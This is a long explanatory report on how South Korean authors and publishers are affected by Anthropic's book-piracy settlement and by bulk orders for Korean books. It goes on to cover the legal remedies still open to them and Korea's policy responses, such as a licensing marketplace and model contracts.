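Foreign buyers approached Kyobo Book Centre, South Korea's largest bookstore chain, as well as Woongjin Booxen. JoongAng Ilbo's *AI、新刊本も狙うか…韓国の大手書店に舞い込んだ「10万冊」の注文*, published on 15 October, reported that Kyobo had been getting bulk inquiries since the start of 2026. Kyobo also runs a wholesale business, so large orders are not unusual in themselves.

The orders were strange because ten foreign companies, including some from the United States and Britain, each asked for one copy apiece of about 100,000 titles, according to Lee. Many called themselves wholesalers. Some denied that the books were for AI training but said the final recipient was a data company. Kyobo refused the orders because it could not rule out AI training.

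*Kyobo rejects suspicious 100,000-book order amid AI copyright fears* (Song, 2026) reports more detail from an official about one of the requests. The buyer had never done business with Kyobo and wanted one copy of every book, whatever the subject. When Kyobo asked who would receive them, the buyer said only that it was a data company, because its contract barred it from saying more. Kyobo says it routinely checks the purpose and recipient of bulk orders, and that this had not caused problems before.

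The Korea Daily's *used books* (2026) describes a different buyer, "company B", a book distributor in Arizona that was looking for second-hand books. In mid-August the company emailed Seoul Book Repository, a former second-hand book centre, asking to buy Korean books regularly by the pallet or container. The centre replied that it had stopped selling used books.

Representatives of the company then visited South Korea from 18 to 21 August and met managers from the second-hand division of Yes24, an online bookseller. They offered to arrange the shipping themselves, so Yes24 would not have known where the books were going. Yes24 says it had never received a request from abroad for so many used books. It heard nothing after the meeting, and no sale followed.

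Company B said American demand for Korean books was growing. That may be true, but its other answers suggest the books were for scanning rather than resale. It told a reporter in October that it wanted one copy of each book and cared more about the number of different titles than the total number of books. The condition of the covers did not matter as long as the pages were complete and readable. A shop that resells books would want attractive covers and extra copies of popular titles, while someone who planned to cut off the covers and scan the pages would need only one complete, readable copy of each book.

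Anthropic mainly wanted adult non-fiction, especially academic and professional books. Fiction was a lower priority, and it excluded comics, children's books, religious books, study guides and magazines. These preferences would leave out many authors on the Works List, whose confirmed titles are all fiction.

Reports conflict on whether Aladin, another large bookseller with second-hand shops, received such inquiries. On 11 October, The Korea Daily wrote that Aladin had not. A week later, the newspaper said company B had emailed second-hand shops run by both Yes24 and Aladin, and 조 also named Aladin among the companies that foreign buyers had approached. An individual shop may have received an email that the head office did not know about, or Aladin may have found the inquiry after giving its first answer.

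Nothing published so far links these requests to Anthropic. Anthropic already had a supplier in South Korea, and other AI companies have the same reasons to want Korean books. Ten companies asking for similar sets of titles could be working for one client or several. The requests show that somebody was trying to build a very large collection of Korean texts, but a bookseller that deals only with a middleman cannot identify the client.

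### A similar sale in Japan

Japanese publishers had a similar dispute a few weeks earlier. Court papers from the American lawsuit mentioned talks between Anthropic and "Nippan Japan", and in September the Japan Book Publishers Association asked the wholesaler Nippan about them. Nippan's parent company admitted that one of its businesses had sold books to Anthropic for about a year from December 2024, according to Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic*. Like Woongjin Booxen, it said it had not known that the books were for AI training.

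Nippan's parent company has since set up a committee to review the ethics of its transactions (Nariai, 2026, *【続報】日販GHD 取引倫理審査委員会を設置 アンソロピックへの書籍大量販売問題受け*). Publishers later found many of the books were out of print or out of stock, according to Entangled Text's *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026). Nippan says it supplied the books from a list Anthropic gave it. On 24 November the publishers' association asked Nippan to find out from Anthropic whether it had used the books for training.

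If Anthropic gave Woongjin Booxen a similar list, the wholesaler should be able to tell Korean publishers which of their books it sold. Its invoices could also show this. No such list has become public.

### Why these books earn no settlement payment

The bought books do not meet the first condition for the Works List because Anthropic did not download them from a pirate library. They also arrived too late, since the first known shipment left Busan more than two years after the settlement's download date.

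The $1.5 billion settlement includes no money for the books scanned in Project Panama, in English or Korean, because Alsup had rejected the proposed class for scanned books.

Han Kang's *The Vegetarian* is on the Works List in Deborah Smith's translation, and Woongjin Booxen may also have sold Anthropic the Korean original, although nobody has published the titles it sold. The settlement should pay the rights holders of the pirated translation about $3,150. For the original, Han would receive only her usual royalty on one copy. If the book cost 18,000 won and her royalty was 10 percent, that would be 1,800 won, or a little over a dollar.

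## What authors of unlisted books can still claim

Authors whose books are not on the Works List gave up nothing in the settlement and can still sue Anthropic over downloading, scanning and training. But a Korean author without a US registration could probably recover very little in an American court, and a South Korean court might be unable to hear most of the claim.

### What class members gave up

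The release in the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* applies only to listed books, but it covers almost everything Anthropic had done with them. Class members gave up claims over the downloading, uploading, scanning, storage and use of their books, including for training. The release also covers copies from other sources, so the owners of a listed novel can no longer sue over a copy from Books3 or a copy that Anthropic bought and scanned in 2024.

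Class members also gave up unknown claims by waiving Section 1542 of the California Civil Code, which normally protects people from signing away claims they have no reason to suspect. If Anthropic's records later show that it trained an early version of Claude on *Human Acts*, Han Kang will not be able to sue over it unless she opted out.

The release does not cover anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025. If the company copied a listed novel again in 2026, the copyright owners can sue over the new copy. They can also sue over what Claude writes, whatever the date. They could have a claim, for instance, if Claude reproduced several pages of Deborah Smith's translation in a reply to a user. It is less clear whether continuing to run a model trained before the cutoff legally counts as a new act. An author could argue that the model itself contains a copy of the book, but would then have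 to show that this copy is not fair use.

The release protects only Anthropic, its subsidiaries and their staff, so class members can still sue any other AI company that took the same book from LibGen.

The release takes effect once any appeal against the settlement itself is over. Appeals about lawyers' fees do not delay it. According to the notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, JND could not pay anyone before then, so the payments in late November suggest that the release is in effect.

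For a Korean author with a listed translation, it also matters which text the release covers. Courtney Milan's *Translations in the Anthropic Settlement* first explains how to look up which work a listing refers to. For *The Vegetarian*, that should be the English edition. The release covers "works on the 'Works List'", so Han and her Korean publisher seem to have kept their claims over the Korean text, including any copy that Anthropic bought through Woongjin Booxen.

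| | Listed book, owner stayed in | Listed book, owner opted out | Unlisted book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the settlement | Yes, if someone claimed the book | No | No |
| Claims over past copying and training | Given up | Kept | Kept |
| Claims over Claude's output | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Claims over copying after 25 August 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Statutory damages for the pirated copy | Given up | Possible | Usually unavailable |

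### Opting out

Owners of listed books could keep all their claims by opting out in time. The court moved the deadline twice, so pages give different dates. The deadline was 7 January 2026 in the first notice to class members and 15 January in the Authors Alliance FAQ. The final deadline was 9 February, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Owners who had opted out had until 9 March to rejoin.

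One owner could opt a book out for everyone with rights in it. An American publisher could therefore have removed a Korean novel from the settlement without the author's agreement, although JND had to try to notify the other owners. Under the notice, owners could not demand money for bringing a book back in.

Opting out was risky. An author who stayed in the settlement can expect a share of about $3,150. Statutory damages usually range from $750 to $30,000. At $30,000, the owners of an opted-out book would need a better than one in ten chance of winning to match that share, before paying a lawyer. At $750, they would be worse off even if they won. The most optimistic authors are counting on $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement.

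### The new lawsuits

The first authors to opt out sued before the deadline passed. On 22 December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers filed a complaint against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) reported. They want $150,000 per work from each company, or $900,000 per work in total, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*.

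The writers filed six individual claims together rather than a class action. They argue that class settlements let companies dispose of valuable claims too cheaply. The court has since split off most of the other companies and combined the case with others against Anthropic, Writer Beware reports. The two sides have agreed to try private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

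A much larger group of about 100 authors, estates and publishers sued Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, on 17 June 2026 (MLex's *Anthropic, co-founders face new US copyright infringement suit from 100 authors* (2026)). This case, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, includes at least two foreign plaintiffs, Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells. The judge also accepted their late opt-out. Michael Kochin, one of the writers in the Carreyrou case, teaches at Tel Aviv University. No Korean author appears to have sued.

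Others are suing on their own. Daniel Gilbert, co-author of a 2007 book about hacking *World of Warcraft*, is representing himself in Massachusetts, according to PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026). His contract with the publisher Wiley lets him keep the whole recovery if he asks Wiley to sue and it declines. Korean authors with American publishers may have a similar clause and should check before agreeing to share any recovery. The academic publisher Cognella sued in California in May. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic exploited Cognella's copyrighted works to build Claude.

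Music publishers, who were never part of the class, have also sued Anthropic over piracy. In January 2026, Universal, Concord and others accused it of using BitTorrent to download song lyrics, a claim they had been unable to add to an earlier suit (Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026)).

Authors have reason to be careful about invitations to join such cases. Writer Beware describes repeated emails from ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm that recruits authors for AI lawsuits and refers them to partner firms. Its website advertised up to $750,000 per work, which assumes the maximum award against each of five companies. Most unregistered books do not qualify for that maximum.

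The opt-out cases will not directly resolve the main question for Korean originals, because most of those originals have no timely US registration. Every book that an owner withdrew from the settlement was on the Works List and so had one.

### Suing in the United States over an unregistered book

A Korean author does not need a US copyright registration to sue in the United States over a novel first published in South Korea. Section 411(a) of the US Copyright Act requires registration before a lawsuit only if the book is a "United States work". Under section 101, a published book is generally a United States work if it first came out in the United States, or came out there and in another treaty country at the same time.

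Whether the owner of a published book must register it before suing depends on where it was first published, not on the author's nationality. An English translation first published in New York is a United States work even if a Korean wrote the original, so its owner must register it before suing. The English translation of *Cursed Bunny* came out first in Britain, so its owners could sue without registering it.

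Under Section 412 of the Act, late registration rules out both statutory damages and an order making the defendant pay the winner's legal fees. This applies to foreign books as well, and registration with the Korea Copyright Commission does not count. An author with an unregistered book would therefore have to pay a lawyer out of any actual damages the court awarded, and few American firms would take such a case for a share of the proceeds.

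Section 504(b) lets an owner recover two kinds of money without a timely registration:

- **The owner's loss.** This could be a lost sale or the fee that Anthropic would have paid for a licence.
- **The infringer's profits.** The owner can claim profits that come from the infringement, as long as the award does not count the same money twice.

A lost licence fee is the more promising basis for a claim. In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI training licence, with the same amount going to the publisher. A Korean novelist could cite such deals as evidence of a market price. But if a court holds that training is lawful and only the pirated copy is unlawful, Anthropic can argue that the author lost only the price of one copy.

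Anthropic's large earnings make a claim for its profits attractive, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Polar Bear Productions v. Timex* (2004) that a copyright owner must first connect the infringer's revenue to the infringement. It would be extremely difficult to show that customers paid for Claude because of one Korean novel among millions of other texts. Under section 504(b), an owner who made that connection would need to prove only Anthropic's gross revenue, and Anthropic would then have to prove its costs and how much of the revenue came from other sources.

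An author could also ask a judge to order Anthropic to stop using the book and destroy its copies, since neither remedy depends on early registration. The settlement already provides most of this for the pirated files, because it requires Anthropic to destroy them even if the book is unlisted. An order would matter more for the scans, which Anthropic may otherwise keep.

### A claim that may not need registration

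Some of the new plaintiffs also rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1202 prohibits removing copyright notices, authors' names and similar details from a work by anyone who knows, or should know, that this will help someone infringe. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most US courts have not required the owner to register the work first. On 1 June, *After Opting Out Of Bartz, Authors File New Suit Against Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a California suit in which opt-out authors made such a claim.

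Anthropic's engineers may have removed authors' names or copyright notices when they cleaned the books for training. A claim over that removal could be worth more to a Korean author than actual damages, but it depends on a link to infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge rejected a similar claim because he had already found that the training was fair use.

### The time limit

Section 507(b) gives a copyright owner three years to sue after a claim arises. Counting from the downloads, the deadline to sue passed in June 2024 for LibGen and in July 2025 for PiLiMi.

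The Ninth Circuit normally applies the discovery rule, which starts the limitations period later, when the copyright owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. A novelist who first heard of the downloads from LTI Korea in October 2026 could argue that the deadline is October 2029. Anthropic would probably reply that the downloads were public knowledge by June 2025, when Judge Alsup described them in his ruling, so the deadline is June 2028. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the discovery rule applies to copyright claims.

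Anthropic is already making this kind of argument against the opt-outs. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that the company wants the court to dismiss the *Shakespeare* claims as too late. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), Anthropic argued in its 9 October 2026 filing that one sentence invoking the discovery rule for 875 works was not enough. The judge had not ruled by then.

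In the same filing, Anthropic raised other points that an individual owner might have to prove. It objected that 67 of the works were registered to someone other than the plaintiff, and that the authors had not explained how they came to own them. It also said the authors had identified "no work, no recipient, and no completed transfer" to support their claim that Anthropic uploaded books to other BitTorrent users.

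The opt-outs can argue that *Bartz* extended their deadline to sue, an argument that owners of unregistered books lack. A class action usually pauses the deadline for people in the proposed class, so that they do not all have to file their own suits while they wait. Anthropic does not accept that the pause covers some of the *Shakespeare* claims, because the *Bartz* complaint did not include them. The three writers who brought *Bartz* only ever proposed a class of registered books, so the owner of an unregistered Korean original was never in it and probably gets no extra time from the case.

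### Other ways to be paid

Claims over unregistered books are too small to bring one at a time, but so far lawyers have not brought a class action that covers them. In May 2026 a group of publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta in *Elsevier v. Meta*. Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* explains that their proposed class, like the Anthropic class, requires registration within five years of publication. The Meta class is narrower in one respect, because a book with only an Amazon number does not qualify.

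Some authors could seek payment from their publishers instead. In September 2026 writers' organisations called on publishers to pay authors for works left unregistered (Authors Guild's *Author Organizations Urge Publishers to Relinquish Anthropic Settlement Claims* (2026)). If an American publisher agreed by contract to register a translation but didn't, the Korean author may have a claim for breach of contract. This would not help with a Korean original, because the Korean publisher had no duty to register it with the US Copyright Office.

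Registering an old book now could still be worthwhile, because if a different company copies the book next year, the author could claim statutory damages from it. Registration cannot bring back statutory damages for Anthropic's downloads, and the Ninth Circuit treats a continuing series of similar infringements as having started with the first one.

### Where US law on training stands

No US appeals court has decided whether training a chatbot on books is fair use. The three rulings closest to that question suggest different answers.

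An author whose book is unlisted would have the best chance before a judge who agreed with Alsup in *Bartz* that keeping a pirated library is unlawful even if training is fair use. The author would not then have to prove that Anthropic used the book in training.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey* on 25 June 2025, did not separate the two in this way. But he left authors another argument, that a model can flood the market with competing books. The 13 authors who sued Meta lost largely because they had no evidence of this. Because the case was not a class action, the result does not bind anyone else.

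Under Chhabria's approach, a Korean novelist would need evidence that AI-written books were reducing sales of novels like hers. Such evidence might be easier to gather for a genre such as web fiction than for literary novels, whose readers often buy a book because of its author.

The third decision went against the AI company. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* that ROSS, a legal research company, had not made fair use of Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. ROSS had copied them to train a search tool that competed with Westlaw. The tool found existing decisions and did not write new text, and the judges distinguished it from generative AI.

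*ROSS* shows that training is not automatically fair use, particularly when the product competes with the copied material. Courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware have to follow it, but not those in California, where most of the suits against Anthropic are pending. Claude also competes less directly with any particular novel than ROSS's search tool did with Westlaw.

### What South Korean law allows

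South Korea's fair use rule, Article 35-5 of its Copyright Act, permits a use that does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Under the article, courts consider four factors similar to the American ones: the purpose and character of the use, the type and purpose of the work, the amount used, and the effect on the work's current or potential market or value.

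Until 2016 the clause listed reporting, criticism, education and research as example purposes. Lawmakers removed these examples to make it more flexible. This helps AI companies, which can rely on the clause without calling their work research. But an author can argue that the market for training licences is part of the "potential market", and that copying without a licence conflicts with normal exploitation of the book.

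The Act has no separate exception for data analysis like those in Japan and the European Union. The narrower Article 35-2 permits temporary copies that a computer makes while processing information, but it would be hard to apply to a permanent library of books.

In a 2023 guide to generative AI and copyright, the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission advised AI companies to secure the right to use works before training on them, for example by paying the owners. The guide does not bind the courts.

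No South Korean court appears to have ruled on AI training. The best-known case began in January 2025, when the broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued the internet company Naver in Seoul, accusing it of training its AI on their news without permission. A ruling would be useful to novelists, though courts often protect factual reporting less strongly than fiction.

An author who won in South Korea could recover money in several ways. Article 125 lets a court treat the infringer's profits as the owner's loss or award a licence fee, and Article 126 lets it set a reasonable amount if the loss is too hard to calculate. Article 125-2 provides statutory damages of up to 10 million won per work (about $7,000), or 50 million won for deliberate infringement for profit. But statutory damages are available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement, so many Korean novelists would face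 the same obstacle at home as in the United States.

The time limit is longer under Article 766 of the Civil Act, which gives a victim three years from learning of the harm and who caused it, but no more than ten years from the act itself. For the 2021 and 2022 downloads, the ten years end in 2031 and 2032.

### Whether a South Korean court could hear the case

These rules help only if a court in South Korea can hear the case and apply South Korean law. Both are doubtful for copying that took place in the United States.

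Article 39 of the Act on Private International Law lets South Korean courts hear a copyright case if the infringement happened in the country, had its result there or was aimed at it. The court can then normally deal only with the harm in South Korea. An author in Seoul could argue that she suffered her loss at home, but a judge might respond that an American company made the copy in the United States and that the result occurred there too. Article 4 might also give the courts jurisdiction, since it covers claims connected with a company's continuous and systematic business in or directed at South Korea. The author would have to connect the copying to Anthropic's sales of Claude to Korean customers.

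Even if the court accepted the case, Article 40 would require it to apply the law of the place of infringement. For downloads and scans in the United States, that would be the US Copyright Act, probably including its time limit. Suing in Seoul would be more convenient for the author but would not provide the advantages of South Korean law.

A claim over Claude's output would fit South Korean law much better. If Claude sent long passages of a Korean novel to a user in Busan, part of the infringement would arguably take place in South Korea, and the author would not have to prove where Anthropic got the book. The settlement does not release such claims, so authors could bring them whether or not their books are listed. They would first need an example of Claude reproducing their text, and no one has published one for a Korean novel.

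## How South Korea responded

By early December 2026, South Korean publishers had organised a marketplace for selling books to AI companies, and the culture ministry had drafted model contracts for such sales. The National Assembly does not appear to have passed any law requiring AI companies to pay for the books they train on or to disclose the titles. Most of the new measures concern future licences for Korean-language books. They do little for the 21 listed translations, because American companies hold the English-language publishing rights to most of those.

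### The survey and the appeal

The bulk orders for Korean-language books prompted more organised action than LTI Korea's notice to authors did. Segye Ilbo's *교보문고에 AI 학습용 의심 도서 대량 구매 문의…출판계 대응 나서* (2026) reported on 15 October that publishers were starting an investigation and a joint response. According to Lee, the Korean Publishers Association, the industry's general trade body, began surveying bookstores, distributors, second-hand booksellers and publishers about suspicious orders the following week. An official said publishing organisations should then form a joint body to work on compensation and legislation.

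A survey can show who ordered books, but not what they did with them. Some sellers may also refuse to answer, as Woongjin Booxen did when Newsis asked how many books it had supplied. No results appear to have come out by early December, and the joint body doesn't seem to exist yet.

The Korean Publishers Society, a separate organisation, appealed for fair compensation when AI companies train on published works. By 21 October more than 240 publishers and organisations had joined the appeal, along with 702 individuals, including authors, translators, illustrators and people who work in publishing. Cho Han-na, who runs the publisher Prunsoop, told Lee that individual owners could not effectively confront large foreign technology companies alone.

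### A marketplace for training licences

The Korean Publishers Association was selling books for AI training before October and soon expanded that business. On 9 November AIWORKS, a company that tests AI systems, announced an agreement with the association to supply book data with the owners' consent. Under the agreement, described in KORIT's *韓国の図書大量海外流出に…出版文化協会、AIで「権利者保護」に着手* (2026), the association negotiates with publishers and buyers and controls the collection of data. AIWORKS cleans and structures the text, checks its quality and provides secure computers.

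A month later the association announced a marketplace called AI PubData, due to open on 14 December. An AI company cannot simply order a book there. Park (2026), in *Platform for trading AI training books to open next week*, describes a slower process:

1. The company searches for the titles it wants.
2. It submits a plan explaining how it will use them.
3. It negotiates a price with each publisher.

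Five partner companies, including the data firm SelectStar, will turn the books into training data. About 300 publishers have agreed to take part and submitted their catalogues. The association had meant to open the marketplace in 2027, but government funding was hard to get, and both publishers and AI companies were keen to trade.

The association recommends charging at least 30 times a book's retail price. Google, which has recently been buying mainly science books, pays an average of about 15 times the retail price for books sold through the association. The table applies these multiples to a novel that costs 18,000 won and includes the Anthropic settlement for comparison.

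| Transaction | Payment for one title |
|---|---|
| One printed copy | 18,000 won |
| Licence at Google's average | 270,000 won |
| Licence at the recommended minimum | 540,000 won |
| Share of the Anthropic settlement | More than 4 million won |

The association's request is modest compared with the last figure. That figure is not a market price for a licence, though, because the settlement compensates owners for piracy.

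Google's purchases show that at least one large AI company will pay for Korean books, but the sums are still small. The association sold about 1.5 billion won's worth of books for AI training in 2025 and about the same amount in 2026 up to early December. If every sale had been an 18,000-won book at Google's average multiple, the association would have sold around 5,600 titles a year. By comparison, Anthropic is thought to have bought about 410,000 printed books through Woongjin Booxen.

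Those printed books would have cost about 7.4 billion won at 18,000 won each, while licences for the same number of titles would have cost about 221 billion won at the recommended minimum. A company that expects US courts to let it scan purchased copies has little reason to pay 30 times as much for licences. It might pay something extra for clean digital files and legal certainty, which second-hand books do not provide.

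The recommended minimum could also cause trouble with the competition authority, because South Korean law prohibits trade associations from fixing their members' prices. The association can reply that its figure is only a guideline and each publisher negotiates separately.

For authors, the larger uncertainty is how publishers will share the money. An ordinary publishing contract gives a South Korean publisher the right to publish a book, but not automatically the right to license it for AI training. The publisher would normally need the author's consent for that, and the author could ask for a share in return. The pricing guideline covers what the AI company pays, but not how the publisher and author divide it.

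### The culture ministry

The Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism has concentrated on making voluntary deals easier. On 23 November it published drafts of two standard contracts for AI training, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련…문체부, 표준계약서 공청회 개최* (2026). One is a licence, which lets a company use a work while the owner keeps the copyright. The other transfers the copyright, which is much riskier for an author because the new owner could license the work to other companies.

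The ministry and the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종) had started work on these contracts in May, five months before the October reports, because the four existing standard contracts did not cover AI training well. They consulted copyright owners, AI developers and data traders, and scheduled a public hearing for 26 November. The ministry planned to issue the final versions by the end of the year. A standard contract can help an author who has received an offer, but it does not require any company to make an offer.

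The ministry also planned to finish a database of rights information by the end of 2026, starting with literature and music. This information is currently scattered among authors, publishers and the organisations that manage rights for them, according to ZDNet Korea's *저작권 등록 때 AI 활용 밝히도록…정부, 제도 개선 추진* (2026). A developer could use the database to look up who owns a work, the licensing terms, and whether the owner accepts AI training at all. At a copyright forum in Seoul on 12 November, the ministry's Park Hyun-sung said developers could get data more predictably, and owners would have more control and a better chance of payment.

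The database could solve a problem for companies that want a licence, but it would not stop others from training without one. An author's recorded refusal would matter in court only if training required permission, which is still unsettled in South Korea.

At the same forum, the ministry announced that people registering a copyright would have to state whether they had used AI and for which parts of the work. AI companies would still have no similar duty to disclose their use of creators' books.

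### The National Assembly

South Korea's main law on AI, the AI Basic Act, came into force in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects South Korean users or the domestic market, so it can cover a company like Anthropic. But its transparency rules mostly require companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI and to label what it produces. Article 34 also requires operators of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to be ready to explain the training data in outline, as far as technically possible. A general chatbot is not normally classed as high-impact, and the outline does not have to name individual books.

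안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that members of the Assembly proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The amendments mainly dealt with security, labelling, and the protection of workers and children.

The amendment closest to the publishers' concerns could hurt publishers. Lee Hoon-ki of the governing Democratic Party and nine other members proposed stating in the Act that companies may use training data that is not personal data. They wanted to fill a gap left by the privacy law. But a novel is not personal data, so an AI company could cite the principle in a dispute over books. The principle probably wouldn't override the Copyright Act, but the Assembly could remove the doubt by clarifying this in the text.

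Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026) reported on 13 October that another amendment, on access to data, had passed. Training data built in government projects must now be available through AI Hub, a public data site, and the government will provide a single guide to where public and private datasets are. These changes make data easier for developers to find but don't help novelists find out who has copied their books.

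The Assembly's culture committee was holding its annual audit when the story broke. On 12 October the Korea Copyright Commission told the committee that it would revise its criteria for registering works made with AI and give more help in resolving disputes, according to ZDNet Korea's *저작권위 "AI 시대 기준 정비…창작자 권익 보호 강화 필요"* (2026). That help is most useful to authors who already know which company copied their books.

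### A duty to disclose training data

Park Jung-in, a copyright specialist at Duksung Women's University, thinks this lack of information is the main problem. Park told Lee that "rights exist but are difficult to exercise in practice". Owners who cannot see what a company has copied have trouble negotiating a licence and even more trouble proving infringement. Park wants a procedure that lets owners check where training data came from and how a company used it.

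The Works List supports this argument. LTI Korea could identify 21 books only because the American lawsuit had produced a searchable list. No such list exists for the books shipped from Busan. The technology scholar Lee Kwang-suk writes in 한겨레21's *‘파나마 프로젝트’가 무너뜨린 건 저작권만이 아니다* (2026) that about 50,000 of the pirated files were reportedly Korean digital editions. If that is right, Anthropic downloaded far more Korean books than the settlement covers, but their publishers have no way to check. A lawsuit in South Korea might not help much either, because parties there have less power to demand each other's documents than they do in American courts.

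A disclosure rule would require AI companies to give copyright owners information, but not to pay them. Its usefulness to owners would depend greatly on what companies had to disclose. The European Union already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes collections of data and does not list every book, so a novelist could read it and still not know whether her novel was included. Park Jung-in's checking procedure could be more useful if it let a novelist ask about one title and get an answer.

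AI companies usually object that their choice of training data is a trade secret. Anthropic, for example, resisted putting its training records into the court file. Secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing the complete recipe for a model, but a much weaker one to answering a question about one book, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from confirmation that *Human Acts* was in a training set. Companies could also object to the cost of answering thousands of requests, but Anthropic could probably automate most of the work for books with its existing catalogues.

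Park Jung-in's argument depends on owners having a right to exercise. According to Segye Ilbo's *종이책 스캔해 AI 모델 학습… 저작권법 위반 적용은 불분명* (2026), it is still unclear whether existing copyright law covers training on scans of purchased books. If courts decide that such training is fair use, an author would learn from disclosure what happened to her book but would gain no claim to payment.

### A licence before use

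Publishers would prefer AI companies to get the owner's permission and agree on a price before copying a book. AI PubData works this way, and the ministry's contracts and database are designed for the same kind of deal. Only this approach lets an author refuse, which matters to writers who do not want AI trained on their work at any price.

The usual objection is that a developer may want hundreds of thousands of books, and finding and negotiating with every owner would take years. The ministry says its database will make owners easier to find, and the association offers a single point of contact for hundreds of publishers. Both would considerably reduce the work for books in print, but they would help less with old books whose publishers have closed or whose authors have died.

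A more serious objection is that a strict South Korean rule might mainly burden South Korean companies. Copyright law normally applies where the copying takes place. A developer in Seoul would need a licence for every Korean novel, while an American rival could buy a copy of each, ship it to the United States and scan it under American law. Lawmakers could instead apply the rule to any company that sells an AI service in South Korea, as the AI Basic Act does with its own rules. But they would have to enforce it against foreign companies for copying that may be legal where it happened, and the US government might treat the rule as a trade barrier.

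Some critics of the AI companies dislike this solution too. Lee Kwang-suk warns in 한겨레21 of a "licensing enclosure", in which big publishers, news companies and associations make private deals and leave individual writers out. Steven Tepp, a former senior lawyer at the US Copyright Office, similarly told the Seoul forum that large AI companies already have contracts with publishers, while individual writers, photographers and composers struggle to get paid, according to ZDNet Korea.

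AI PubData partly addresses this criticism by giving small publishers a negotiator they could not afford on their own, but it does not give authors separate representation in the negotiations.

### Use first, payment afterwards

In a December 2025 draft action plan, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, which reports to the president, proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted works without permission and compensate the owners later. The price would still have to be set, either through negotiations afterward or by an official tariff.

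This suits developers, who could start work immediately without worrying that one missing permission might make a whole dataset unlawful. Organisations of creators and media companies opposed it because copyright owners would lose the power to refuse. These owners would also have little bargaining power, since a company that has already trained its model has little reason to offer a good price.

Supporters can fairly reply that some owners are impossible to find, and that requiring their permission would make their books unavailable to everyone. But this justifies only a much narrower exception. Article 50 of the Copyright Act already lets people use a published work whose owner they cannot find after a proper search, if they get official approval and pay compensation. The Assembly could adapt that procedure for large collections of books while preserving the right to refuse for owners who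 are easy to find, such as Han Kang or her publisher.

Payment afterwards also depends heavily on disclosure, because the owner has to rely on the company to report what it copied. Under a licence, the owner knows about the use because the company had to ask. In its plans of November 2026, the ministry leans towards permission in advance, although it has not ruled out other changes to the law.

### Payment through a rights body

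Collective payment would spare both sides from negotiating over each book. AI companies would pay one organisation, which would divide the money among authors and publishers. The organisation could sell licences in advance or collect compensation afterwards, so this approach can be combined with either of the previous two.

South Korea has long had such a system for schools. Textbook publishers and teachers can use parts of published works without asking the author. They pay compensation to the Korea Literature and Arts Copyright Association, which the culture ministry has designated to collect it, and authors apply to the association for their share.

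In October 2024, a week after Han Kang won the Nobel Prize, it emerged that the association had never paid her any of this money. Its website listed 34 uses of her work, 11 in textbooks and the rest in teaching or teaching support. The association said that it needed her personal details and consent before it could pay, and that it had sent notices through publishers since 2017 but had not obtained her contact information. Assembly member Kim Jae-won, whose office uncovered the case, called this explanation absurd, according to asiae.co.kr's *Why Didn't They Pay Royalties for Han River Works?*

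Other authors had gone unpaid too, and the association had left a total of 10.487 billion won unpaid over ten years. With the ministry's approval, it may spend money left unclaimed for five years on public purposes, and it had spent about 13.8 billion won this way in a decade. Almost half of that went on surveys of how people used copyrighted works (4.04 billion won) and on improving how it distributed payments (2.52 billion won).

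The 10.487 billion won does not give a failure rate, because the total paid to authors over the same period is missing. The association might have distributed most of what it collected. But Han was one of South Korea's best-known novelists even before the Nobel Prize, and several large publishers knew how to reach her. If the system could not pay her in seven years of trying, it had probably failed to pay many less famous writers.

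An AI scheme would be harder to run because a trained model contains no list of its sources, whereas a textbook prints the author's name next to the extract. The payments could also be too small for authors to bother applying. If AI companies paid 10 billion won a year for 400,000 books, each book would earn 25,000 won before costs, and the author might receive half of that.

The Anthropic settlement shows that a collective payment can reach more people. Owners claimed more than nine-tenths of the listed books, partly because the payments were large enough to be worth claiming and partly because publishers had to supply contact details for the other owners. A South Korean scheme could easily copy that rule. Publishers already send royalties to their living authors, so they could pass on a payment or an address, with the author's consent, when they register a book in the ministry's new database.

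The scheme would also need a rule for unclaimed money. An organisation that may eventually spend what it fails to distribute has less reason to look for the owners, even if it acts in good faith. Publishing the names and amounts every year and keeping the money available for more than five years would help.

Lee Kwang-suk goes further, proposing that writers bargain with AI companies through unions and cooperatives. He cites the American screenwriters' and actors' strikes, although the strikers won their terms on AI from film and television studios, not AI developers. Novelists would find it harder to put pressure on a company that already has their books.

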